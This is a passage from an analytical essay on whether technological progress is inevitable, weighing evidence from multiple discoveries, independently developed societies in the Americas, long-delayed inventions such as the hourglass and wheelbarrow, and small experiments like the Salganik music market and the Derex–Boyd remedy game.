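The fit is good except in the last row. The psychologist Dean Simonton tested the model more formally. According to *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, he found in 1978 that it could account for almost all the variation in both Merton's counts and those of Ogburn and Thomas. The model also implied a large proportion of total failures, so he called scientific and technical advance "to a large measure indeterminate". A year later he compared three explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance came out best, followed by the spirit of the age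 and then individual genius.

Li and colleagues found that the Poisson model fails because a few discoveries have far more independent discoverers than it predicts. They found this in their own data, in Merton's, in Simonton's and in a databank of protein structures. The excess in the last row of Merton's table is a small example. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton had the mathematics wrong but was right that discoveries are inevitable.

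The second half of that claim does not follow. One natural reason for a long tail is that some discoveries have more people pursuing them than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other half an average of 0.1. The overall average is still 1, but 60 per cent of the discoveries made are now multiples, up from 42 per cent when every discovery has the same average. People also miss 53 per cent of the possible discoveries, up from 37 per cent. Both shares rise because the discoverers are concentrated on one half of the possible discoveries. Multiples are therefore good evidence about the questions that attract many people and weak evidence about the rest.

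### Objections to the counts

Critics have long complained that the discoveries these lists group together are not really the same. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn studied the conservation of energy, a standard example with about a dozen supposed discoverers, and concluded that the case was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*). The scientists had found different pieces, which others later assembled. Almost any two achievements will match if the description is loose enough. Bell and Gray count as simultaneous inventors if the invention is "a device that transmits speech by wire", but might not if it is "a telephone with a liquid transmitter".

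Stricter definitions reduce the number of multiples but do not remove them. *Re-inventing Willis* traces a handful of mathematical models and counts a rediscovery only if somebody reached the same result in the same way. Almost all of the models still appear at least twice. The branching process, which describes how family names or chain reactions grow or die out, appears in the 1840s, the 1870s, 1922 and several times in the following decades. Backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, has a similar history.

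Many of these rediscoveries are decades apart, but Merton would have accepted them. *Revolutions in Chemistry* quotes him as arguing that discoveries far apart on the calendar may be simultaneous in "social and cultural time". That is reasonable if the question is whether people would have made a discovery at all, but a discovery repeated after eighty years is evidence that its timing was only very loosely determined.

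Judging whether inventions were independent is as hard as judging whether they were the same. Lemley admits that the rival claimants to the laser had been working together, so he does not count it as a true case of independent invention. But he does list the sequencing of the human genome by a public project and a private company, although each knew about the other.

Michaël Bikard, a researcher on innovation, found a way to look for what he calls idea twins without relying on historians. Scientists often cite several papers inside one pair of brackets. If they repeatedly cite the same two papers together this way, they probably credit both with the same finding. *How common is independent discovery?*, a review by the economist Matt Clancy, reports that Bikard's algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Paired papers were similar in wording and came out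 close together, often back to back in the same issue of a journal.

This still measures whether scientists treat two papers as equivalent, which does not guarantee that the teams worked separately. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a newer method and checked 80 highly cited papers that its algorithm had flagged. It judged 64 of them to be simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same scientists had published one finding across several papers. That left 34 of the original 80 as independent simultaneous discoveries.

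Clancy's main objection is that lists of famous multiples are selective. They show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody compiled a matching list of ideas that only one person had. Studies of whole populations find that multiples are much less common than the lists suggest. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened to their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, that implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project.

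Other fields give similar results. Nearly all biologists who work out a protein's structure deposit it in a shared databank before they publish, so the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter et al., 2020) looked for technical terms that were new to the field. Clancy calculates that 5.6 per cent of these terms were introduced by more than one paper in the same year, but thinks 2 to 3 per cent is a fairer figure because some of the papers probably had the same authors. He puts formal disputes over who invented first at about 0.02 per cent of American patent applications.

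Clancy calculates that if the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Under the Poisson model, if only 2.9 per cent of the discoveries made were multiples, the average number of discoverers per potential discovery would be about 0.06, and people would be missing about 94 per cent of what they could find.

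These rates come mostly from ordinary results. Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be important, and rare for the rest. This weakens the selection objection for anyone interested in major technologies. The telephone is not a representative invention, but the question is usually whether someone else would have invented things like the telephone, rather than solved the structure of an obscure protein.

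There is also reason to think that every count is too low, because people who are about to make a discovery stop once somebody else announces it. Inventors check patent records before spending years on a project, and academics search the literature. After a change in American law in 2000, the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Clancy reports a study that found a 5 to 15 per cent fall in later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Some inventors had evidently been reinventing things because they could not see that somebody else had already applied.

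Merton was right that some singletons are interrupted multiples, but he also saw an error in the other direction. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. Without that number, Merton wrote, nobody can say how many competent scientists a problem needs before a solution becomes likely. Nobody knows which of these two large gaps in the record is bigger.

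### What multiples imply about order

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison. That makes it hard to believe the light bulb depended on Edison. But the fact that several people invented the same thing doesn't show whether it had to come before or after some other invention.

Catalogues of simultaneous invention bear on the order of inventions indirectly, through dates. If rivals were close behind the winner, removing the winner would have caused only a short delay, so the invention's date would vary little if history ran again. Whether two inventions could swap places depends on how far apart their dates were and how much each date would vary.

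Suppose, for illustration, that each invention's date would follow a bell curve across reruns of history, with a standard deviation of 5 years, so that about two-thirds of reruns put it within 5 years of its average date. If the dates of two inventions vary independently, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 7 years (5 times the square root of 2). Two inventions whose average dates are 10 years apart would then swap order in about 8 per cent of reruns, and two whose average dates are 3 years apart would swap in about 34 per cent.

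If ten inventions were expected 3 years apart, all ten would arrive in the expected order in fewer than 3 per cent of reruns, but the first would arrive after the last in fewer than one in ten thousand. Barnett and colleagues expect technologies to arrive in "roughly" the same order. With these numbers, they would be right over a generation and wrong over a few years. The numbers also require that no invention depends on another. If one does, the two cannot swap places.

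Nobody has measured the real standard deviation, and an estimate from the catalogues would be too low. Compilers notice inventions made twice within a short time, so the lists leave out those that a second inventor would have reached only thirty years later. They also leave out true singletons, which Lemley notes often came from a mistake or an accident in an experiment. The dates of those inventions presumably vary most.

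The biggest limitation of these lists is that the rival inventors worked under the same historical conditions. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain developed the jet engine at roughly the same time, while both countries were building up their air forces. During the Second World War, people in Germany, Britain and the United States worked on early computers, partly because their armed forces needed calculations. The jet engine would still have been invented without Whittle, but it is much less clear what would have happened if Europe had been at peace and uninterested in fast aircraft. Simultaneous invention does not settle this, because peace would have affected both men.

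Shared conditions can also make the order of inventions more stable. In the illustration above, suppose that wars and recessions shift both dates in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.8. The two inventions expected 3 years apart would then swap in only about 17 per cent of reruns, half as often as before. But events that favour one technology over the other, such as money going to one line of work at the other's expense, make swaps more likely because they pull the two dates in different directions.

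Lemley's explanations for why multiples happen support the same point. He thinks inventors converge partly because they share the same physics and body of knowledge, and partly because customers suddenly want something or a component such as a battery suddenly becomes cheap. Governments and companies can't change the physics, but they do change demand, prices and what researchers know, and any such change would affect all the rivals at once.

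Merton applied this to research funding. Officials in his day wanted to stop paying several teams to solve the same problem, but he warned that the duplication was part of what made solutions likely. With only one grant, or very few, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

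## Separated societies and inventions that came late

Rival inventors such as Bell and Gray lived in the same society, so the Americas are a better test of what a different society would have invented. They are the closest thing we have to a second run of history, because people entered them from Siberia during the last Ice Age and almost no technology crossed between them and the rest of the world from then until 1492.

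### The same inventions at different dates

The dates below are rounded estimates for the earliest good evidence. Archaeologists dispute several of them and disagree about which early settlements count as cities. Mesoamerica extends roughly from central Mexico to Honduras.

| | Mesopotamia and neighbours | Mesoamerica | Andes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9000 BC | 7000 BC | before 6000 BC |
| Metalworking | 8000 BC | AD 700 | 2000 BC |
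| Cities | 3500 BC | 500 BC | 2600 BC |
| Writing | 3200 BC | 500 BC | none |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3500 BC | none (toys only) | none |

Farming is the best case for convergence. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* counts about a dozen regions, across both hemispheres, where people independently domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages. But all of these starts followed the shift to a steadier climate after the Ice Age. Their dates may roughly agree because of that shift, and not because technology itself follows a schedule.

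The dates of later inventions agree much less. Mesoamericans began writing about 2,700 years after Mesopotamians did, and began working metal more than 8,000 years after people in the Near East first beat copper into beads. They apparently learned metalworking from South America rather than inventing it independently.

Barnett and colleagues also list zero among the things that the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common. The Spanish got it from India by way of the Arab world. Indian mathematicians and the Maya invented it independently, and the Maya were writing a sign for zero by the fourth century AD.

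### One sequence or several

The order of inventions also differed between societies. Mesopotamians were smelting copper well over a thousand years before they wrote anything down, whereas Mesoamericans wrote for more than a thousand years before they worked metal. Andean peoples had metal, cities and eventually a large empire without writing. Neither metalworking nor writing is a prerequisite for the other, so neither had to come first.

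Some sequences look more regular. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) mapped data on 868 cultures onto a family tree of the world's languages to estimate which traits tended to come first. Grain growing most likely came before states, and it predicted the later appearance of taxation. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes. Intensive farming, which many scholars had thought necessary for a state, was as likely to be a result of state formation as a cause of it. The method infers order from relationships between cultures, not from dated remains, and the tendencies it finds have exceptions, such as the Incas, who taxed their subjects in labour but never developed writing.

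Kevin Kelly makes the much stronger claim in *Progression of the Inevitable* that technology follows one general sequence on every continent. He relies partly on the archaeologist John Rowe, who listed 60 parallels between the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including slingshots and counting boards. Kelly's main evidence is a catalogue by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. On a scale where 1 means the innovations arrived in an identical order, Kelly found a correlation of 0.93 across the three Old World regions and 0.85 when he added the Americas.

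Some of the parallels in these figures may be inherited, because people carried tools and skills with them when they walked out of Africa and later into America. Troeng treats the parallels as independent because the regions were so far apart, but distance does little to rule out contact over tens of thousands of years.

The other problem is arithmetical. A correlation of 0.93 sounds close to a fixed order, yet it leaves room for a lot of shuffling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two regions each make the same n inventions, that these fall into successive eras of m inventions, and that the order within each era is completely random. The expected rank correlation between the regions is

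1 − (m² − 1)/(n² − 1).

With 48 inventions in four eras of twelve, that comes to 0.94. Kelly's result is therefore about what we would expect if stone flakes always came long before sewing but nothing fixed the order of the twelve inventions within each era. It supports determinism over tens of thousands of years but has little bearing on whether determinism holds over decades.

Kelly also names sequences that he thinks hold everywhere without any obvious cause. He writes that metalwork does not have to follow pottery but always does. However, hunters around the Great Lakes of North America hammered natural copper into points and knives thousands of years before anyone there made pots. The rule is easier to defend if "metalwork" means smelting, but then it has an obvious cause, because smelting needs a very hot furnace and potters had already learned to make hot kilns.

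### Carts, cords and bronze

The most famous difference is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that separated civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on small figures, usually described as toys, but never on carts. A lack of roads does not easily explain the absence of carts, since the Maya built raised limestone causeways, one more than sixty miles long.

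The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animal fit to pull a cart. Drago rejects it because people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but simply loaded cargo onto their backs. The llama argument is weaker than he thinks, because the Incas lived thousands of kilometres from the people who made the wheeled toys and did not have the idea of the wheel. The wheelbarrow argument is better, though Europeans had carts for several thousand years before they thought of the wheelbarrow. The aftermath of the conquest doesn't settle the matter, because the Spanish brought carts and oxen together.

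Barnett and colleagues can account for all this, because they claim convergence only among societies "facing similar problems and resource constraints". This condition weakens their theory. Domesticated animals count as a resource, but if habits, tastes and existing substitutes also count, almost any divergence is consistent with the theory.

The Inca state met its need for accounts with a method that no Old World empire used. Its officials recorded censuses and stores on khipus, bundles of knotted cords in which the type and position of a knot stood for a number. Scholars still disagree about how far khipus could also record language.

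Separated societies used metal differently. Andean smiths were superb at gilding and alloying, and for most of their history they used these skills for ornaments and ritual objects. Bronze tools became common only late, and nobody in the Americas smelted iron. In the Near East, the same early knowledge of copper led to ploughshares and swords. Someone who knew only the Andean history would not have predicted that weapons would be central to metallurgy.

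### Whether premodern societies count

A determinist can accept all these differences and still argue that premodern societies are a poor guide to modern ones. In *No True Scotland* (2026), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas examines five criteria that people use, often without noticing, to decide which societies count as technological civilisations, and finds none of them satisfactory.

Some people decide which societies count by looking for familiar features such as stone monuments, roads and armies. This makes convergence circular, because every society that counts will have the required technologies by definition. It also leaves out the Neolithic Britons who built Silbury Hill, a mound that Maas compares with the pyramids of Giza in age and volume. A test of lasting art favours stone over wood and song. A test of how well a society treated its people would exclude oppressive states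 whose technology plainly worked, and a test of endurance would exclude powerful states that fell to rivals with simpler equipment.

The idea Maas takes most seriously is that only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution matter. Heilbroner came close to it in a later essay, writing that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. Maas answers that most advanced farming states never industrialised either, and that historians do not agree on what made the difference. If cheap coal was decisive, earlier choices about mining matter and few others do. If the printing press was decisive, its prerequisites matter. If the cause was a culture of improvement, the earlier technological path may hardly matter.

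He proposes including societies as evidence based on what they achieved, and judging convergent and divergent cases alike on their own terms. He accepts that we can learn more from the recent past. This settles which cases to include but not how much weight to give them. There is good reason to give old divergences less weight, since many of them lasted because no rival was near enough to test them. Khipus, for example, served the Incas until the Spanish arrived. Two companies selling in the same market are not isolated in this way. But Aztec irrigation and street grids must then count for less too, and determinists who cite those cannot dismiss the absence of carts.

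### Inventions that could have come sooner

Separated societies show what people did with different materials, while late inventions provide a test within one society. If technologies appear as soon as their prerequisites are in place, long gaps should be rare. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* offers a simple model in which an invention must be technically possible, which includes having the right components, materials and manufacturing methods, and must have a market. A delay is puzzling only if both conditions were met.

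| Invention | Last clear prerequisite | Earliest good evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourglass | blown glass, about 2,000 years ago | 1338 | about 1,300 years |
| Wheelbarrow in Europe | the wheel, about 3500 BC | 13th century | about 4,700 years |
| Two-wheeled riding machine | ancient, if wood and iron were enough | 1817 | up to 2,000 years or more |
| Safety bicycle | cheap, accurate chains and bearings, 19th century | 1885 | a few decades |
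| Movable type in China | woodblock printing, about AD 700 | 1040s | about 350 years |
| Movable type in Europe | local paper mills, 13th century | about 1450 | under 200 years |

Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who is compiling a large timeline of linked inventions, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the hourglass appeared surprisingly late. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, but the first evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built mechanical clocks. Poor materials are an unlikely cause, since early makers just tied two glass bulbs together at the neck. Low demand is a more plausible one, because water clocks worked well enough on land and sand was more useful at sea, where the water sloshed about. Earlier hourglasses may also have broken and left no trace.

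The explanation that nobody thought of it is harder to dismiss for the wheelbarrow. A wheelbarrow needs a wheel, some planks and two handles, and it lets one person move a load that would otherwise take two. The Chinese had it by the second century AD. *Romae Industriae* disputes the popular explanation that the Roman world had no wheelbarrows because slaves made labour cheap. It argues that labour was the largest cost of production with or without slavery, so owners still had reason to save it, and concludes that Rome lacked only the ideas and a culture that produced and spread them. The evidence that the wheelbarrow was absent may also be incomplete, since building accounts from Eleusis in Greece, written in the late fifth century BC, mention what seems to be a one-wheeled vehicle.

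The lag for the bicycle depends on which machine we mean. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a two-wheeler that riders pushed along with their feet. It looks like something a Roman cartwright could have made, except that it reportedly ran on brass bearings, which may have been essential. Demand may also have mattered, because the failed harvests of 1816 had made horses expensive to feed. The chain-driven safety bicycle needed accurate, affordable parts, and it came fairly quickly once they were available.

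Movable type appeared in Europe relatively soon after East Asia, but its use in the two regions then diverged for a long time. Bi Sheng made type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Korean printers were casting it in metal before Gutenberg was born. *What innovations changed the human world for ever* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) notes that printing began in East Asia but spread most fully in Europe. Chinese printers needed thousands of different characters, and carved woodblocks worked well for them, whereas European printers needed only a few trays of letters. But script was not entirely a fixed constraint, since Korea gained an alphabet in the 1440s but its scholars kept writing in Chinese.

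Individual puzzles like these don't show how common long delays are. Brian Potter has tried to find out by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. The economist Alex Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) that most could not have come much sooner. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio, which appeared around 1880. The earliest feasible date was therefore the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The inventions with long delays include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, with shorter delays for the Jacquard loom and canning.

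This is the best evidence so far that prerequisites govern timing, but the "earliest feasible date" is a judgement by a model trained on histories that explain why things happened when they did. The sample also includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it omits any that have been feasible for centuries but still don't exist.

Even the short delays are long for anyone trying to steer technology. Tabarrok counts the aeroplane as arriving only just after its earliest possible date, but the gap was about fifteen years. With longer delays, inventions could have come in a very different order. Chemists could make ether in the sixteenth century, but surgeons began using it as an anaesthetic only in the 1840s. Had someone noticed the effect in 1600 and used it, anaesthesia would have come before the steam engine.

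### Mokyr's world without the Industrial Revolution

Potter's method takes the prerequisites as given. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, asks how inevitable the prerequisites were. He thinks we should ask whether non-Western societies would eventually have made the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. In his view, lists of simultaneous inventions answer the wrong question. He argues that humanity would probably never have seen digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors if the West had never existed.

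Mokyr separates what people know about nature from the techniques they build on it. Contingency can enter at three points: people may not acquire the knowledge, they may not turn it into a technique, and a society may not adopt the technique. The knowledge matters most because people who understand why a technique works can search deliberately for the next step. A technique can be valuable even when its users know only that it works, but they soon run out of ways to improve it. On this view, Europe's advantage was a different way of studying and exploiting nature. Other societies also had markets and capable institutions, and in the fifteenth century Chinese ships easily rivalled the best European ones.

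Mokyr expects that without industrialisation, trade and good government would have brought spells of weak growth, which wars and population pressure would then have undone. He offers places that rejected or could not absorb Western influence as a rough picture of that world, but admits that they are not a random sample and that their reaction to the West distorts the comparison.

Mokyr's argument is persuasive that the timing of industrialisation could have been different, but much less persuasive that it might never have happened. Europe industrialised a few centuries after it was roughly level with China, which is too short a period to show that China, India or anyone else would not have done so in another thousand years. Bostrom's completion conjecture is easily compatible with a delay of that length. Mokyr also concedes that he cannot say which other paths history might have taken, only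 that they existed.

### Thin and uneven records

Archaeologists can study only what lasted. Maas cites wooden towers that the Kushan built near modern Peshawar in the second century AD. By his account they were 400 to 700 feet tall, and they eventually burned down after lightning strikes. A new find can move an invention's first known date back, but that date moves forward only if the earlier evidence turns out to be wrong. Measured lags for ancient inventions are therefore more likely to be too long than too short.

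Scholars also choose their cases knowing how they turned out. *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* follows societies from villages through chiefdoms to states, but it covers only societies that became states and so omits those where the sequence stalled. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Advances in archaeology allow us to understand political evolution and social change* rejects a uniform path and stresses how often exchange, conquest and war redirected particular societies. Larger datasets help only partly. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, six of which used the same historical database, Seshat.

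Above all, there are very few independent cases to compare. People started farming independently in about a dozen regions, but they invented writing independently only three or four times. Some of the other regions might have invented it too if a neighbour's script had not reached them first, but nobody can say how many. Industrialisation happened independently once, and every later industrial economy could copy from the first.

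## Small-scale reruns of history

Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning the whole history of technology, which nobody can do. But researchers have rerun much smaller processes, such as teenagers choosing songs and students mixing imaginary medicines. They have also studied accidents that disrupted some scientific fields but not similar ones.

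### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds were eight histories with the same starting point.

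The team measured each song's appeal by the choices of people who could not see the download counts. To measure unpredictability, the team compared a song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. A song with 10 per cent of downloads in one world, 4 per cent in another and 1 per cent in a third would score 6 percentage points, the average of 6, 9 and 3. Some variation would occur by chance without any social influence, so the team also randomly split the people who had not seen the counts into halves and compared songs' shares between them. The shares differed more between worlds than between halves.

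The team ran two versions of the experiment. One showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the other ranked them by downloads, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. In the ranked version the hits were bigger and harder to predict. Songs that people liked when choosing alone seldom flopped, and songs they disliked seldom became hits, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in between. Salganik and colleagues argue that success looks predictable afterwards because observers see only one world, where there seems to be a clear consensus about which songs were good.

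*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

All 48 songs existed in every world, so these experiments can't show whether, when or in what order people invent things. They test which of several available options people adopt, which bears on the use of technology and, where rival designs compete, on its form. Even there, popularity is not the same as technical merit. A listener who downloads the worse of two songs loses almost nothing, whereas a railway that buys the worse of two engines burns extra coal every year. Buyers who can measure performance should be less likely to follow others to a worse choice.

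Other differences work in the opposite direction. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside their experiment, where people see advertising and reviews and can talk to each other. Downloads also did nothing to improve a song, while a technology often gets better or cheaper as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns.

### Two paths to a better medicine

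Unlike songs, inventions often depend on earlier inventions. For *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) designed a computer game with this dependence. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and asked them to make a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had six ingredients and combined three at a time, with repeats allowed, which gives 56 possible remedies. Each remedy earned points, and two also gave the player a new ingredient. One of these two remedies opened a path we can call A, and the other opened path B.

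On path A, players needed the first ingredient to get the second, and the second to get the third. Path B worked the same way and was just as rewarding. To get past the third step, players had to combine the third ingredients from both paths.

In twelve of the groups, all six players saw after every round what the others had made and how it had scored. The other twelve groups started as three separate pairs, and for the first 36 of the 72 rounds players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns to visit another pair for three rounds before going home. The percentages that Derex and Boyd report work out as follows:

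| Third-step ingredients discovered | Groups in full contact | Groups of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Path A only | 6 | 4 |
| Path B only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 |

The groups in full contact were reruns from the same starting point, and they went in different directions. Progress along one path also seems to have kept them from advancing along the other. No group succeeded on both paths. If the six successes on path A and the four on path B had fallen among the twelve groups at random, the chance of this would have been only about 3 per cent.

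Derex and Boyd blame imitation. In almost 70 per cent of cases, players took up a better ingredient within two rounds of its discovery. Soon the whole group was on one path, and players would have lost points by starting again on the other. These groups produced their best remedy after 35 rounds on average and then stopped improving. The separated pairs made slower progress at first, but they often took different paths, and visitors then carried results between them. All seven groups that held both third-step ingredients combined them. In three of the other five, all the pairs had happened to choose the same path. The other two converged on one path after the visits began.

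The direction of discovery in this game depended on who was in contact with whom, something governments and companies can influence. It may also have depended on a detail as trivial as colour. More groups followed path A, and Derex and Boyd suspect this was because players liked to combine warm-coloured ingredients.

However, Derex and Boyd designed both the two paths and the need to combine them, so no group could discover a third path. They acknowledge that an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts gave the opposite result, with better-connected groups solving a difficult problem more successfully. In that task, players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump to any point, so a group stuck in a poor place could leave it in one move. How much early choices matter therefore depends on the structure of the problem, and nobody knows the structure of the problem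 that real inventors face.

The game also lasted only half an hour, with 72 rounds of 25 seconds. Derex and Boyd paid players according to their total score, so every unsuccessful experiment cost them money. In *Emergence of innovations in networked populations with reputation-driven interactions*, Gallarta-Sáenz, Pérez-Martínez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2024) simulated a version of the task with no time limit. Their 1,000 simulated people met in pairs, pooled three ingredients and passed any discovery to their acquaintances. Each run continued until somebody combined the two paths.

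Each simulated person picked an ingredient with probability f/s, where f is the ingredient's value and s is the total value of all the ingredients that person knew. The six starting ingredients are worth 4.8 together, and the three discoveries on one path are worth 4.8, 10.9 and 18.8. Somebody who knows all of these but nothing from the other path picks a starting ingredient only about 12 per cent of the time (4.8/39.3). Opening the other path requires picking three starting ingredients at once, so it happens rarely, but the chance never falls to zero.

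The simulation also varied how people chose partners. The probability of choosing a person was proportional to their total score raised to the power γ, so when γ was 0, everyone was equally likely to be chosen, and when γ was 1, someone with twice the score was twice as likely. A moderate preference for skilled partners brought the combined discovery sooner than random meetings did. A very strong preference was harmful because it concentrated knowledge in a few people and left too little variety.

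In the simulation, each run continued until the combined discovery was made, so the pattern of contact could affect only when it came. Among the students, the pattern of contact determined whether they made the discovery at all in the time they had. Both results are compatible with Bostrom's conjecture, but neither tests it.

*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) simulated 600 people who lived in one group or were split into 5, 10 or 60, with occasional visits between groups. Whether people had to learn from those on other technological paths depended on how much knowledge an invention required. To improve an item of complexity C, a person had to know at least C^r different items. When r was 1, a person who had followed a single path knew enough to improve an item. When r was 1.6, improving an item of complexity 5 took about 13 items, which a person could collect only by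 learning from people on other paths.

Splitting the population did harm when r was 1, because small groups forgot complicated skills. Splitting it into five groups worked best when r was 1.3, and ten groups worked best when r was 1.6. Frequent visits removed the advantage by making all the groups alike. Derex and colleagues suggest that Europe's political divisions may have helped its Industrial Revolution, since its many states could pursue different lines of work and still learn from each other. That would fit the contrast with China, but the model shows only that this is possible.

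### When a leading scientist dies

Real scientists work on problems that no experimenter has set up, and sometimes one of them dies unexpectedly. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still doing research, at a median age of 61. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

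For each paper that came out of a star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, the team used an algorithm to find closely related papers by any author, and treated each cluster as a subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields, with an average of about 76 papers each by the year of death. They matched these with 31,142 subfields in which a comparable star had not died, and compared how the number of new papers changed in the two sets. This removes any general growth or decline that affected both. The two sets had followed similar trends before the deaths.

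After a star died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they would have otherwise, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years the outsiders' gain had fully offset the co-authors' loss. The outsiders' gain was largest, at about 38 per cent, for papers in the top 1 per cent by citations, and there was no gain for papers in the bottom quarter.

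Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but used different ideas. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that did cite work from within it did not rise. But Azoulay and colleagues found no radical break with earlier work when they applied the disruption index, which Li and colleagues later used to look for multiples.

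Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist on the scientist's own ground. The stars had apparently not kept them out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three were journal editors. After a star's death, outsiders' papers increased by about 13 per cent if the star had been among the more highly cited half, and by about 4 per cent, which could be chance, if not. Outsiders did not move in when several of the star's surviving colleagues sat on grant panels. These last two comparisons show only correlations, because deaths do not fall at random among kinds of subfield.

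The study supports both sides of the debate over whether individuals are replaceable. Other people filled the gap, as a believer in multiples would predict, but they filled it with different work, so the star's presence had affected the subfield's direction. The outsiders published no more in total and did less in the fields they came from, so any progress they brought forward in the subfield probably caused delays elsewhere, which the study did not trace.

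The races that Hill and Stein recorded among structural biologists are closer to pure delay. When two teams are working on closely related proteins, the slower team's result suggests that without the faster team, scientists would have found much the same structure a little later. Nature fixes a protein's shape, so a rerun could hardly give a different answer. But such races were rare, and the order in which scientists study proteins may depend a good deal on who happens to be interested in them.

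Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results far beyond the life sciences, where small groups work on narrow subjects. Where research needs expensive and specialised equipment, they expect insiders to take over when a leader dies. They also leave open whether the results hold for industrial research, where researchers' choices depend on the market. If a firm's chief engineer dies, its customers still want the same product, so the successor should stay on a similar course.

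### Clancy's middle position

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy combines evidence of this kind into an overall judgement. He starts from Gould's idea of replaying the tape of life and asks what technology would look like in a parallel history that split from ours soon after *Homo sapiens* evolved. He considers only societies where technological improvement has become normal, so he sets aside Mokyr's question of whether that would have happened without Europe.

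Clancy gives three main reasons for thinking that path dependence, in which an outcome depends on earlier steps, is strong. First, small-scale reruns show a noticeable effect. Second, the number of possible technologies is probably enormous, because people make new ones by combining old ones, and they have explored the possibilities haphazardly and incompletely. Third, a few of the options people discover get an early lead, often by accident, and then keep it because success brings more success.

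He then gives reasons to think path dependence has limits. The number of possible technologies may not matter much if only a few are useful, and the same may be true of the forms living things can take. Researchers can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Unlike biological evolution, inventors can look ahead and compare possibilities. Finally, in some economic models, the share of useful combinations shrinks as the total number grows, but people who can survey the growing total still produce steady exponential growth.

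Clancy concludes that policy can probably have a big effect on the "timing, sequence, and details of technologies", but that major technological paradigms will tend to appear eventually in one way or another. Of the five things that can vary, he treats whether a technology appears as nearly determined, and when, in what order and in what form it appears as contingent. His view is close to Bostrom's and far from that of Barnett and colleagues.

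Experiments like those above support Clancy's claim that early accidents matter. His claim that they matter only within limits rests mostly on general arguments about nature and human foresight, and the experiments can't test it. The music market had no fact of nature for people to converge on, and in the game of remedies the experimenters had decided what there was to find. Clancy's conclusion also depends on what counts as a major paradigm. Few people would deny that a technological society would eventually use electricity, but it is much less obvious that such a society would build its cities around the private car.

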